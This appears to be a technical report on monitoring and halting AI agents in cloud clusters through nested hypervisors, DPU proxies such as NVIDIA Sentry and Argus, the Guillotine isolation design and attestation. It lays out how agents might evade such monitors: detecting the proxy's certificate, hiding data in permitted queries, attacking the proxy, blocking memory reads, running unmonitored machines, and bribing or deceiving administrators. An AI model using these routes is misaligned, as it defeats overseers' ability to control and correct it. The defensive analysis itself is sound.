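The auditor can use page permissions to control which code the guest may run. *HyperForce* (Gadaleta, Nikiforakis and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier system, SecVisor, in which a tiny hypervisor allows only approved code to run with the privileges of the guest's operating system. Under SecVisor, an agent that gained administrator rights could not install a modified operating system core to hide its activity. SecVisor doesn't stop attacks that rearrange fragments of approved code into something harmful, because every fragment passes the check.

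The auditor's hypervisor can also read any page of the guest's ordinary memory, including data that the guest encrypts before sending it over the network. Finding and understanding that data is difficult.

### The semantic gap

From outside, the guest's memory is a long series of bytes, without the names and structure that the guest's own software gives them. Security researchers call this difference the semantic gap. To list the programs running in a Linux guest, for example, the auditor's software has to:

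1. find the guest's page tables through a processor register;
2. use them to translate the address at which Linux keeps its list of programs;
3. map the corresponding pages into its own memory;
4. pick out the program's name and the address of the next entry, whose positions vary with the version of Linux and how the tenant built it.

Gadaleta and colleagues identify finding and mapping these pages as a major source of overhead in monitoring from outside. Errors are also likely. If the tenant updates Linux without telling the auditor, the monitor may read the wrong part of memory and return nonsense. An intruder who controls the operating system can also remove a program from the list while it continues to run.

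AI software widens the gap. A prompt may exist in memory as a series of numbers, one per token, which the auditor can't turn back into words without the model's vocabulary table. An agent's request to a website may be readable for only a few milliseconds before the guest encrypts it and reuses the memory. To catch it, the auditor needs to know which function sends such requests and force an exit whenever the guest calls that function. A cooperative tenant can supply the vocabulary table, the addresses of the relevant functions and an agreed version of the operating system.

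Even without the tenant's help, the auditor can check whether parts of the guest that should never change have changed, because this requires little understanding of their contents. Hello rootKitty, an earlier monitor that Gadaleta and colleagues used in their experiments, maps selected parts of the guest's operating system, hashes them and compares each hash with a stored value. This would reveal some tampering but wouldn't show what an agent was doing.

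HyperForce avoids much of the translation by running the monitoring code inside the guest, where it can use the operating system's own functions. To protect this code from intruders in the guest, the hypervisor makes the pages that hold it read-only and triggers the code with interrupts from a virtual device. The hypervisor also protects the table that the processor uses to find the code for each interrupt.

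Gadaleta and colleagues rebuilt Hello rootKitty in this way. The new version checked 15,000 objects in the guest's operating system every four seconds, whereas the original could take up to six. An intruder could still make a change and undo it between two checks, so an auditor should vary the interval unpredictably. The tenant also has to load the monitoring code into its guest before the checks can start.

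A monitor's response to an intrusion can reveal the monitor. Di Pietro and Lombardi note that reacting quickly conflicts with staying hidden. They suggest disguising the reaction as routine maintenance, such as a restart from a clean copy or a move to another server. Alternatively, the monitor can take a snapshot and wait, but the intruder may do more damage in the meantime.

### The gap that GPU passthrough leaves

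Most of an AI system's computation runs on GPUs, and with passthrough the auditor's hypervisor handles almost none of it. In a nested system, the operator passes the GPU to the rented virtual machine, and the auditor's hypervisor passes it on to the guest.

Both steps depend on the IOMMU, a memory-management unit for devices. A GPU reads and writes the server's memory without going through the processor, and the IOMMU translates the addresses it uses and blocks any not in its table. IOMMUs available in 2010 translated each address only once, so the Turtles software imitated an IOMMU for the middle hypervisor and combined the two sets of translations, much as it did for the processor's memory.

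After this preparation, the driver in the guest starts a GPU job by writing commands into memory and then writing to a control register on the GPU. Neither write needs to cause a VM exit. The GPU fetches the commands and data through the IOMMU, computes, and keeps most of the results in its own memory. When it finishes, it may send an interrupt. Interrupts did cause exits on the hardware that Ben-Yehuda and colleagues used, but a driver can do without them by repeatedly checking whether the device has finished, as the driver for their network card did.

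This matters less to an auditor investigating an agent's actions than to one who wants to know what model the tenant is training. An agent's tool calls pass through the guest's processors and network card, where the auditor's hypervisor can record them, and the model's answers have to return to ordinary memory before other programs can use them.

The auditor can regain some control over the GPU by changing how the guest reaches it.

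| Method | What the auditor learns about GPU work | What the auditor can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passthrough alone | Little beyond setup and any interrupts | The guest's processors, but not work already on the GPU |
| Intercepting GPU calls | Each operation and each copy of data that the guest requests | The next operation |
| Mediated device | When jobs start and finish | The next job or time slot |
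| Revoking device access | Nothing | New jobs and transfers to or from the guest's memory |

AI programs normally use a GPU through a library supplied by the GPU's maker. The auditor can intercept these calls by replacing the library in the guest with one that forwards every call to a service outside the guest, which has sole access to the GPU and carries out the request. Di Pietro and Lombardi list vCUDA, GViM and VOCL as examples. A log of these calls could help the auditor distinguish training from inference, since it would show the backward pass. The auditor could also stop the workload cleanly between two operations.

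But the service has to reproduce a large library that changes with each new generation of GPU, and handle a great many calls per second. The tenant's prompts and model weights also pass through it, so the tenant has to trust the service with its most valuable secrets. The semantic gap also remains, because the auditor can't tell from a record of a matrix multiplication what the model was being asked to do.

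A mediated device gives the guest direct access to the parts of the GPU that matter most for speed and routes other operations through the hypervisor. Intel's GVT-g, which Belkhiri and Dagenais used for their tracing experiments, works this way. Di Pietro and Lombardi also describe time-sharing, in which the hypervisor gives virtual machines direct use of the GPU one at a time. An auditor who controlled the schedule could halt the guest's GPU work by withholding its next time slot.

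These methods depend on support from the GPU's maker, which Di Pietro and Lombardi described in 2018 as limited. The methods are mainly meant to let several customers share one GPU. A tenant that rents eight whole GPUs per server has no reason of its own to accept them, so the auditor would have to require them.

The auditor can revoke the guest's access to the GPU without help from the GPU's maker. The auditor's hypervisor removes the GPU's control registers from the guest's memory table, so the driver's next attempt to submit work causes an exit. The hypervisor also deletes the GPU's entries from the IOMMU table, so the GPU can no longer fetch commands from the guest's memory or return results to it. The operator's hypervisor has to apply both changes to the real hardware.

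A job that needs only the GPU's own memory will continue until it finishes or the auditor's hypervisor resets the device. GPUs in the same server may also have direct links to one another that bypass the IOMMU. Losing access will probably crash the driver, and a training run would then lose its progress since the last checkpoint. Revocation is still the most practical of these methods for an emergency halt, because the guest can use its GPUs at nearly full speed until access is revoked. For ordinary monitoring, the auditor could combine revocation with a virtual network card that records the agent's contact with the outside world.

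### The operator below and the account holder outside

The auditor's hypervisor can check and restrict the guest, but the operator's hypervisor can read or alter both. The operator's hypervisor writes merged versions of the auditor's control record and memory table, and the processor uses these instead of the auditor's originals. If the auditor forbids access to page 300, a dishonest operator can allow it in the merged table, and the auditor's hypervisor will receive no notice when the guest uses the page.

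Nesting also gives the operator a routine way to hide events from the auditor. In the Turtles design, the operator's hypervisor handles some exits alone and resumes the guest without involving the middle hypervisor, which has no record of them. Events that concern only the physical server must be handled this way, but a dishonest operator could treat other events the same way. It could also copy the keys the auditor uses to sign its logs, or restore the auditor's hypervisor to an earlier state, erasing what it had recorded since. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary management tools already let employees copy a virtual machine's memory and disks or secretly clone the whole machine.

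A nested hypervisor helps most when the auditor distrusts the tenant or the AI system but has reason to trust the operator. It adds little when the developer owns the data centre and so controls the lower hypervisor too. Support for nesting also adds hypervisor code with flaws that an attacker inside a virtual machine can exploit, as Ishii and colleagues stress.

Whether the tenant can avoid the monitor also depends on who holds the cloud account. If the tenant rents the machine and agrees to install the auditor's hypervisor, it can still delete the machine or start another one without the monitor. The auditor could instead rent the machines in its own name and let the tenant run guests on them. The tenant could then not remove the monitor through the cloud's control panel, but the auditor would become responsible for keeping the tenant's service running. Alternatively, the tenant could keep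 the account, and the operator could refuse to start any machine in it without the approved hypervisor.

Using a bare-metal server would avoid the operator's hypervisor. The auditor's hypervisor would run directly in the processor's hypervisor mode, so a `cpuid` instruction would cause one exit instead of thirteen, and no other hypervisor could change the memory tables. The operator would have to ensure that the server always started the auditor's software first, which Lambda, for example, could do through the DPU. But the operator would still control the DPU, the firmware and the management controller, and might be able to use them to interfere with the auditor's hypervisor.

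## Placing the monitor on separate processors

An auditor's hypervisor runs on the same processor as the guest it supervises. The two take turns on the same cores and leave traces in the same caches, and at every VM exit the hypervisor processes input the guest has prepared. A flaw in the code that handles this input can let an intruder in the guest take over the hypervisor. A monitor with its own processor and memory is harder to reach because the guest has no instruction that reads or changes the monitor's memory. An intruder has to attack the monitor through the messages it accepts, such as network packets and storage requests.

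### AWS Nitro

Cloud operators adopted separate processors long before anyone proposed using them to oversee AI. AWS introduced its Nitro System in 2017, mainly to make its servers faster and to protect them from tenants. Nitro moves most of the hypervisor's work onto cards with their own processors. Some cards handle the network and storage, and one card, the controller, manages the whole server. A security chip on the motherboard prevents the main processor from altering the server's firmware. Only a small hypervisor remains on the main processor, where it divides up memory and processor time. Bare-metal machines have no hypervisor.

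The hypervisor waits for commands from the controller card and doesn't open connections of its own. An intruder who escaped from a guest into the hypervisor would still have to break into the card to reach AWS's management network.

These cards would be a good place for an auditor's controls. A guest's network packets and its requests to AWS's storage pass through them, even on bare metal. If AWS cut off a server at the card, no program on the main processor could reconnect it. But the cards don't handle the work that a guest sends to its GPUs, and the guest encrypts much of its network traffic before it reaches them.

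AWS also says that its own staff have no way to log in to a Nitro server or read a guest's memory. This restriction benefits tenants, but it also means AWS has no existing way to let an auditor inspect a guest. AWS would have to build one and persuade its customers that nobody else could use it.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, defended this general approach in an essay of 23 November 2026. *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that he wrote that trust comes from engineering systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". He compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort for a driver kept safe by the ordinary brakes and steering. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he also recommended that an agent have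 no permissions beyond those of the person operating it, and that developers stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously. Companies would apply all of these measures to themselves, so the measures don't settle whether an outsider should be able to use a kill switch.

### OpenShell and Sentry

In 2026, NVIDIA announced a system designed for AI agents. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, the system has a software layer called OpenShell and a hardware layer called Sentry.

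OpenShell, an open-source program from NVIDIA, is designed to run each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. The agent has no permissions by default, and a policy grants it access to particular files, networks, tools and credentials. The agent must start inside the sandbox because, according to NVIDIA, a control that the agent can decline to invoke "is not an effective security control". Any agents it creates also receive sandboxes with limits they cannot exceed.

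OpenShell keeps its rules out of the agent's reach, but it runs on the same computer as the agent. Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?* explains that OpenShell restricts access to files through Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel. An agent that found a flaw in the kernel might therefore remove the restrictions.

Sentry is meant to keep working after such an escape, because it runs on a separate DPU, NVIDIA's BlueField-4. NVIDIA (2026) recommends running the agents on servers with its Vera processors and connecting each server to the language model only through the DPU.

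The example cluster doesn't meet that condition, because the tenant runs agents on the same machines that serve the model. A prompt could go from an agent to a GPU in the same server without crossing the network card. Sentry could still check the agent's contact with outside services, but it could check the agent's exchanges with the model only if the tenant ran the two on separate servers. The tenant might, for example, reserve 8 servers for agents and use the other 120 for the model.

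### One agent request, step by step

Suppose an agent on one of those 8 servers tries to make a payment through an outside company's website. NVIDIA outlines the main stages of Sentry's design in an AI-generated summary at the top of its technical post. With the usual workings of such proxies filled in, the request would proceed as follows:

1. The agent's software opens a connection to the payment service. The packets reach the DPU, which passes them to DOCA Tower, a proxy that stands between the agent and the outside world. The agent doesn't have to be told to use it.
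2. Tower ends the encrypted connection at the DPU. It answers in place of the payment service, decrypts the request and prepares a second encrypted connection to the real service. For this to work, the agent's software must accept the proxy's certificate, a digital identity document.
3. Tower checks the request against rules written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that receives a description of a request and returns a decision. A rule might allow payments of up to $500 to listed suppliers.
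4. Sentry also checks which program sent the request. The rules can require that the agent's container, a package holding a program and the files it needs, has an approved hash and includes only approved software.
5. An AI model may look for signs that the agent has drifted from its normal behaviour. It can do this before Tower forwards the request, which delays it, or in parallel, which means that a harmful payment may go through before the alarm.
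6. Tower forwards the request or blocks it. If the violation is serious, Sentry can cut off the agent's other communications too. The DPU keeps a record designed to reveal later tampering.

Decryption gives Tower much more information than a cloud operator's ordinary network records contain. Those records can show that an agent contacted a payment company, but the decrypted traffic can also show the amount and the recipient. It can include passwords, customers' data and the tenant's prompts, which anyone who controls Tower can read.

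An agent could try to hide a message by encrypting it a second time. Tower would detect unreadable data inside the decrypted request and could block it, although some legitimate programs also send data in this form. It is harder to write rules that catch information hidden in permitted requests. For example, an agent that is allowed to use a search engine can put a stolen password in a search query.

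NVIDIA describes Sentry as operating beyond the agent's "reach and knowledge", but the claim about knowledge is doubtful. An agent that can run ordinary network tools can inspect the certificate it receives and see that the proxy's certificate authority issued it, not the one the payment company uses. The agent will also notice when a request fails. Once it knows about the monitor, it may behave better.

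Separate hardware doesn't protect the monitor from attacks in the messages an agent sends. The proxy has to interpret these messages, and programs that interpret complicated messages often contain flaws, so an agent might construct a request that crashes the proxy or takes it over. If an AI model on the DPU reads the messages, the agent could also try to persuade the model that a forbidden action is harmless.

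### Reading the server's memory from the DPU

The DPU can also read the server's memory. DOCA Argus, another NVIDIA program, does this from the DPU using direct memory access, which lets devices read a computer's memory without involving its processor. Argus doesn't need any monitoring software on the server.

Argus faces the same semantic gap as a hypervisor. NVIDIA says Argus bridges it by identifying the version of Linux on the server and loading a map of where that version keeps its lists of programs and connections. Argus then translates the raw bytes into a description of what is running. It computes hashes of programs and libraries and compares them with a list of expected software. Copies of the same container should behave alike, so Argus can also raise an alarm when one starts an unfamiliar program or opens an unusual connection.

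If an agent in the example cluster started a "reverse shell", which gives someone at another computer a command line on the server, Argus could report the program that started it, the address at the other end and the amount of data transferred. An auditor with only the operator's network records would see the connection but not the program.

A related program, DOCA Vault, controls access to stored files. The DPU presents network storage to the server as a local disk, so each request to open, read or write a file passes through the DPU. Vault uses Argus to identify the program that made the request, then applies the access rules. A tenant could allow the program that serves its model to read the weights while denying every agent access to the same file. An auditor could use a log of these requests to see when a training run saved a new version of the model.

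These programs can monitor only part of an AI workload. Argus reads the server's ordinary memory, so it can find prompts and tool calls but not the calculations inside the GPUs. A confidential VM would hide even those prompts, because the DPU would either read only encrypted data or have no access to the memory.

On bare metal, the tenant's operating system normally controls the IOMMU, which decides what memory each device may read. An agent that took over that operating system might use the IOMMU to block the DPU's reads or redirect them to harmless pages. In its account of Argus, NVIDIA doesn't explain how it prevents this. Failed reads should at least raise an alarm, but reads of substituted pages might not.

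Argus is also available on older hardware than Sentry. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a guide for system administrators, explains how to install it on bare-metal servers with BlueField-3 cards. The guide uses a "zero-trust" mode, which prevents the server's operating system from managing the card. Without this restriction, an agent with administrator rights on the server could reconfigure the card.

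### The claims about speed and overhead

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain a misbehaving agent within milliseconds, but as of late November 2026 there appear to be no published independent tests of this. The claim is plausible for the last step alone, blocking traffic, since a network card can begin dropping packets very quickly. Recognizing that something is wrong may take much longer. Sentry can immediately refuse a request to a forbidden address because it breaks a simple rule, but an agent that collects customer records a few at a time may look normal for hours.

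A delay of a few milliseconds may be short enough to prevent some harms but not others. At 800 gigabits a second, the highest speed NVIDIA gives for enforcing its network rules, a server could send 500 megabytes in 5 milliseconds, enough for a large collection of passwords. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes and would take at least 1.4 seconds to send, so a quick response could prevent most of them from leaving.

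NVIDIA also says that Argus doesn't affect the performance of AI workloads and that its security software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than other systems that install nothing on the server. It gives no test method or measurements for either claim, and doesn't say how long the slower systems take to detect threats. Akamai, which sells security software for BlueField cards, advertises "zero performance overhead" in *Protecting AI Factories*.

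Moving security work to a DPU frees the server's main processor. But a proxy still needs time to decrypt and check a request, and Argus uses some of the server's memory bandwidth each time it reads memory. Tests would be needed to show whether a tenant would notice either effect.

### Guillotine's two sets of cores

A DPU leaves the guest in direct control of its GPUs. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a workshop paper, proposes removing that control by redesigning the computer around the monitor. The paper describes chips that nobody has built and reports no prototype or performance measurements. Its design covers models that have finished training, and assumes that such a model may deliberately study its surroundings to find a way out.

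Each machine would have two sets of processor cores. Model cores would run the AI system's software, and hypervisor cores would run only the monitor. Each set would have its own memory and caches, and the chip would have no wires through which a model core could read the hypervisor's memory. On an ordinary processor, the guest and hypervisor share internal parts, and privilege levels enforce the boundary between them. An attacker can sometimes deduce secrets from those shared parts, for instance by measuring whether the other program has displaced data from a cache. Giving the hypervisor its own cores, caches and memory would eliminate many of these leaks.

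The access would work in one direction. A hypervisor core could:

- pause a model core, examine or change its registers, and resume it one instruction at a time;
- read and write the memory of a paused model core;
- set a watch on a memory address;
- erase data left in a model core's caches and other internal parts;
- switch the core off.

The hypervisor cores could also lock the memory settings of the model cores, so that the AI system could not change its program code or load new code for the processor to execute. Mickens and colleagues hope this will prevent a model from rewriting itself. However, an agent with an interpreter for a language such as Python could still write and run scripts, because the interpreter treats them as data.

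Guillotine calls each channel between the model and a device a port. To send a network message, a model core would write the request into a small area of shared memory and signal a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core would examine the request, operate the network card itself if it approved, and put the answer in the shared area. A limit on the rate of signals would prevent the model from overwhelming the hypervisor core. Disks, industrial machines and GPUs would also have ports, and the model would have no direct access to any device.

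This design would close the gap that GPU passthrough leaves, because the hypervisor cores would handle every command to a GPU. They could filter the model's prompts and answers, and inspect, change or interrupt its intermediate calculations. But today's systems use passthrough to avoid handling each command in software. Mickens and colleagues don't discuss the direct links that let the GPUs in a server exchange data. If those exchanges had to pass through ports, a model spread over eight GPUs might run much more slowly.

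A separate misbehaviour detector would determine whether the monitor acts on what it observes. Mickens and colleagues treat this detector as a black box and list several existing techniques that could serve. The whole design depends on the detector, so even perfect isolation would be of little use if it classified a harmful request as harmless.

A Guillotine hypervisor would also identify itself to other computers with a certificate, signed by an AI regulator, warning them that they were connected to a potentially dangerous model. It would refuse connections from other Guillotine hypervisors to keep models from improving one another. Taken literally, this rule would prevent any two of the 128 servers from sharing the work of one large model.

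### Six isolation levels

Guillotine would respond to danger by moving the model to a stricter level of isolation.

| Level | What happens | What it takes to return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the usual checks | Nothing |
| Probation | The monitor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs | A change of settings |
| Severed | All ports close, but the model cores keep their power | Reopening the ports |
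| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables | Reconnecting the cables and restarting |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the machinery damages the cables | Replacing the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the equipment around them | Building a new facility |

The severed level is probably the most useful to an auditor. The model can't contact anyone or send new work to the GPUs, but its memory remains available for inspection. The hypervisor cores can also feed it simulated inputs to see how it responds. At the offline level, cutting the power erases ordinary memory.

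Seven administrators would control these levels from a console with its own wires to the hypervisor cores. Any three could impose a stricter level, but relaxing the level would take at least five. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys, would check that enough administrators had agreed before the system relaxed the level. The monitor's software could tighten the restrictions without a vote but could never loosen them.

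Suppose a model tries to bribe or deceive the administrators, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving in. The chance that at least five give in, which is enough to set the model free, is about one in 5,700. The chance that at least three give in is about one in 39. Three administrators could not free the model, but they could take it offline, and the other four could not restore it because that takes five votes.

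Administrators who work in the same office and read the same messages are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the true risk of losing five could be much higher. Mickens and colleagues also set the same threshold for every stricter level, so three administrators could order the destruction of a data centre as easily as extra logging. An auditor would have good reason to ask for a higher threshold for the two levels that cause physical damage.

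The console and the hypervisor cores would also exchange heartbeats, short messages confirming that each is still working. If either side stopped receiving them, the system would go offline, so an attacker could not gain time by cutting the wires to the console. But a model that took over a hypervisor core could keep sending heartbeats, and the core would appear to be working normally.

False alarms could be frequent in a large cluster. If each of the 128 servers lost its heartbeat by accident once a year, a server would go offline about every three days. Bringing it back requires relaxing the isolation level, so five administrators would have to agree each time. Waiting longer before disconnecting would reduce these interruptions but give a real attacker more time.

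### Who holds the keys

A separate processor makes the monitor independent of the guest. Whether it is also independent of the tenant and the cloud operator depends on who can change the monitor's software and rules.

| Design | Who controls it | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro | AWS | AWS's agreement to report events or carry out a halt |
| OpenShell | Whoever administers the agent's machine, usually the tenant | Proof that the tenant hasn't changed the policy |
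| Sentry and Argus | Whoever administers the DPU, usually the cloud operator when the tenant rents the server | Control of the rules, or at least notice of any change |
| Guillotine | Seven administrators | Enough of the seven positions to prevent the others from acting alone |

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that watches them, while the system's operator sets the policies for what the agents may do. A fault in NVIDIA's designs or theft of its software-signing keys could affect both. The company is also unlikely to want its monitors to interrupt customers more often than necessary.

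When a cloud operator runs Sentry, an agent that escapes from its sandbox still has to defeat the DPU, but the operator's administrators can permit a forbidden address, stop Argus or load a different program onto the card. Like a nested hypervisor, Sentry would therefore suit an auditor who trusts the operator but not the agent or the tenant.

The operator could share control of the DPU by requiring the auditor's signature on every change to its rules and software. The card would reject any unsigned change, even one from the operator's staff. The auditor's public key would have to be part of the card's protected startup software, because otherwise the operator could replace the key. The operator could still disconnect the card or move the tenant to a server without one, but the auditor would notice when the expected reports stopped.

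Mickens and colleagues don't specify who would appoint Guillotine's seven administrators. If all seven worked for the tenant, the vote would protect against a few corrupt employees but not against a decision by the company. If the auditor instead appointed three and the tenant and the operator two each, the auditor could impose a stricter level alone. The tenant and the operator, with four votes between them, could not relax it without the auditor's help, and the auditor could not restart the model alone.

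Mickens and colleagues say important management decisions should require a vote, but give thresholds only for changing the isolation levels. The same console loads the monitor's software onto the hypervisor cores. If one person could replace that software without a vote, the new version could ignore the isolation levels. Updates would therefore need at least the five votes required to relax a level.

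## Proving to the auditor that the agreed monitor is running

Whoever administers a machine could replace the auditor's monitor with a version that reports nothing, and a remote auditor can't inspect the server to find out. Remote attestation gives the auditor a statement of which software the processor has loaded, signed by the processor itself.

### One attestation, step by step

The processor's maker fuses a secret into each chip during manufacture, and the chip uses it to certify the keys that sign its reports. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and the chip adds that hash to a running total:

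new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and on their order, so changing one line of the monitor's code would change it. For a confidential VM, the processor also hashes the initial contents of the guest's memory.

Suppose the auditor and the tenant have agreed on a guest image that contains both the AI software and the monitor. The auditor calculates the hash that this image should produce, then checks one of the 128 servers in the example cluster:

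1. The auditor sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. The guest gives the processor the nonce and a public key that it has just created.
3. The processor writes a report containing the hash of the loaded software, its own firmware versions, the nonce and a hash of the guest's key. It signs the report.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the certificates behind it. These link the signing key to a particular chip, and the chip to the maker's root certificate, of which the auditor keeps a copy.
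5. The auditor checks that the nonce is the right one, that the firmware has no known flaws, and that the software's hash equals the agreed value.
6. The auditor uses the guest's key to open an encrypted connection to that guest.

The nonce stops the tenant from loading different software and then resending an old report. The guest's key ties the connection to the report, so a dishonest operator can't forward the auditor's request to a compliant server and return that server's genuine report.

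Some customers' apps already perform a similar check before sending data to a private AI service. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the smaller company Tinfoil as running such services in production. An auditor could reuse much of what these companies have built. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but the post does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

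### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that a genuine chip of a known type loaded software with a particular hash. The report would reveal some kinds of cheating but not others.

| What a dishonest tenant might do | Would the report reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Load an altered monitor | Yes, the hash would differ |
| Run the agreed software on outdated firmware | Yes, if the auditor checks the version |
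| Switch off logging through a setting outside the hash | No |
| Change a program after the guest has started | No |
| Run an unmonitored virtual machine beside the approved one | No |

The hash also does not show whether the software is harmless. The auditor has to read the source code and confirm that the loaded file was built from it. Ideally anyone could rebuild an identical file from the same source, but Gloria Z notes that few projects have achieved this. Developers often rely instead on a build service such as GitHub Actions, which the auditor must then also trust.

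Settings are easy to overlook, but an unmeasured setting could stop a monitor from recording anything even if its code is exactly as agreed. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and, according to Gloria Z, stressed that incomplete measurement was a source of vulnerabilities. Tinfoil includes its configuration file in what the hardware measures, and the first program to run in the guest enforces that file's requirements.

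Repeating the attestation doesn't reveal later changes, because the processor reports the software it measured at launch. An intruder who takes over the guest's operating system after launch could replace a program on disk, and the next report would contain the same hash.

Gloria Z calls the possibility of a second, unmonitored virtual machine the "gaping hole" in using attestation for AI governance. If a data centre had 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of them could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. The same share of the example cluster, about ten GPUs, would take about three years. The auditor must therefore account for all the hardware as well as check the software on each approved machine.

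### Keys that only approved software receives

Attestation can also prevent a guest from doing its job until it passes the check. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how a model's owner can distribute the weights only in encrypted form, while a separate key-release authority holds the decryption key and a list of approved hashes. After starting, the guest requests the key by presenting an attestation report. If the report meets the policy, the authority sends the key, and the guest decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

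An auditor who ran the key-release authority, or shared control of it, could make the monitor a condition of using the model. If a tenant removed the monitor, the guest's hash would change and the guest could not load the weights. Gloria Z adds that the guest should also not accept customer data before the check, because it would then hold sensitive data before anyone had confirmed what it was running.

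This works well against a company that deploys another developer's model, but less well against the developer, which normally has an unencrypted copy of the weights and could run the model on any server. To bind the developer, the auditor would have to control something the developer couldn't supply for itself, such as a credential that customers' apps require before they connect. Alternatively, the developer could train the model entirely inside confidential VMs that release checkpoints only in encrypted form, so that no unencrypted copy existed outside them.

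A guest can keep using a key until the guest shuts down, unless the key expires first and the guest has to request another. The administrators of the key-release authority also become an attractive target. NVIDIA says its confidential computing doesn't address the danger of a compromised administrator.

### Why encryption blinds a monitor below the guest

Chip makers designed confidential VMs to protect tenants from cloud operators. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that no software can read and hides the guest's registers from the hypervisor. An operator's employee who copies the memory gets only encrypted data, and so does an auditor who inspects the guest through the operator's hypervisor.

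Cloud operators already face a conflict between monitoring guests and keeping their memory confidential. Google's hypervisor includes a scanner that examines guests' memory for cryptocurrency miners and rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's activity). According to Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, the scanner never processes memory from confidential machines.

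NVIDIA points out that the operator can still switch off the guest or cut its network. But the operator can't read the guest's memory to decide whether a halt is justified, or keep a readable copy as evidence.

An auditor could insist on ordinary, unencrypted virtual machines, but the tenant would then have to expose its model weights and its customers' prompts to the cloud operator. The alternative is to keep the encryption and run the monitor on the tenant's side of it.

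In the simplest version, the monitor is part of the AI service. Gloria Z suggests that the agreed software could pass every prompt through a safety classifier and record information about each request in a tamper-evident log. Flagged conversations would go to a second attested system, which would decide what to do about them. The auditor would check the software without needing to read ordinary users' conversations. However, a monitor that shares an operating system with an agent is vulnerable if the agent gains administrator rights.

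### Introspection from inside the encryption

AMD's confidential VMs can have up to four internal privilege levels. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) runs a monitoring agent (a small program, not an AI agent) at the highest level and the guest's operating system at a lower one. The monitoring agent can read the guest's memory and registers, pause the guest, and set traps that trigger when the guest uses a particular memory page or function. The processor prevents even a compromised guest operating system from altering the monitoring agent.

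Arm's confidential VMs, called Realms, have no such internal levels. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the monitor in the Realm Management Monitor, a trusted program that manages the Realms. The operator's hypervisor can't read or change this program but must call it each time it runs a Realm, so RealmEye can scan the guest's memory before letting it resume. The guest can't change anything during the scan.

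RealmEye reads Linux's internal list of running programs, which may include programs that the guest's ordinary tools don't show. It also checks the table Linux uses to find the code that handles each program request, such as opening a file. Rootkits often redirect entries in this table to their own code, so RealmEye flags any entry that points outside the operating system's code.

When the owner requests a scan, the request passes through the operator's hypervisor, so a dishonest operator could warn an intruder, who could then restore the original table before the scan. In RealmEye's periodic mode, the trusted program chooses the scan times itself, and the hypervisor can't tell which of its calls will include a scan. RealmEye encrypts the results before the hypervisor forwards them.

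Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye with Diamorphine, a real Linux rootkit. RealmEye found the process that Diamorphine had hidden and flagged both table entries it had changed, with no false alarms. But Diamorphine leaves its hidden process in Linux's internal list, and the first check could miss a rootkit that removed its process from that list.

The RealmEye tests ran on a simulator because no commercial hardware with Arm's new protection existed, so its speed on a real machine is unknown. The prototype also uses a fixed encryption key, which a real system would replace with one negotiated after attestation. Its automatic scans return only a count of programs and a status code. An auditor monitoring an AI agent would have to add checks for prompts or tool calls, and would again have to work out what the raw memory means, which is the semantic gap.

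Both systems send their results to the tenant who owns the virtual machine and wants to find intruders. An auditor needs the same access when the tenant is under suspicion. The tenant would have to agree in advance to a version that accepts the auditor's requests and encrypts its answers with the auditor's key. Attestation could then show whether the tenant, or on Arm the operator, had installed that version.

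### A list of permitted programs

Introspection may find a harmful program only after it has run. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) describes a system that checks programs before they start. The system also uses the highest privilege level inside an AMD confidential VM.

When someone tries to start a program or load a library, modified code in the guest's Linux kernel interrupts the operation and sends a request to the monitor. The monitor reads the program's machine code from memory, hashes it and looks for the hash in a list of rules signed by a trusted third party, which could be an auditor. The monitor then sends Linux a decision to allow or block the operation. Each new list carries a number that prevents the tenant from reinstalling an older, more permissive one.

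The monitor also extends attestation beyond launch. It logs every decision and adds the hash of each log entry to a running total, as the chip does when the machine starts. When the auditor sends a nonce, the monitor returns the log with a signed copy of the total. The auditor recalculates the total from the log, and the result will differ from the signed total if anyone has deleted, changed or reordered an entry.

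Mao and Chang built the system on an AMD server. With the rules in force, starting a program with 4 kilobytes of code took 1.11 times as long as usual, and starting one with 1 megabyte took about nine times as long because the monitor had more to hash. They did not report testing the prototype against attacks, so the case for its security rests on their reasoning about the design.

That reasoning assumes that the guest's kernel reports every attempt to run a program. The monitor makes the decision, but an intruder who changed the kernel might stop the requests from reaching it. An auditor could combine PS-UIE with introspection that watches the relevant part of the kernel.

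Like Guillotine's memory locks, the list doesn't cover scripts that a permitted interpreter runs. PS-UIE would stop an agent from downloading and running an unapproved password-cracking program, but an agent with access to Python could write a slower one in Python. By default, the system refuses to run machine code that a program generates in memory. This blocks a common method of attack but may also block legitimate software that compiles code as it runs.

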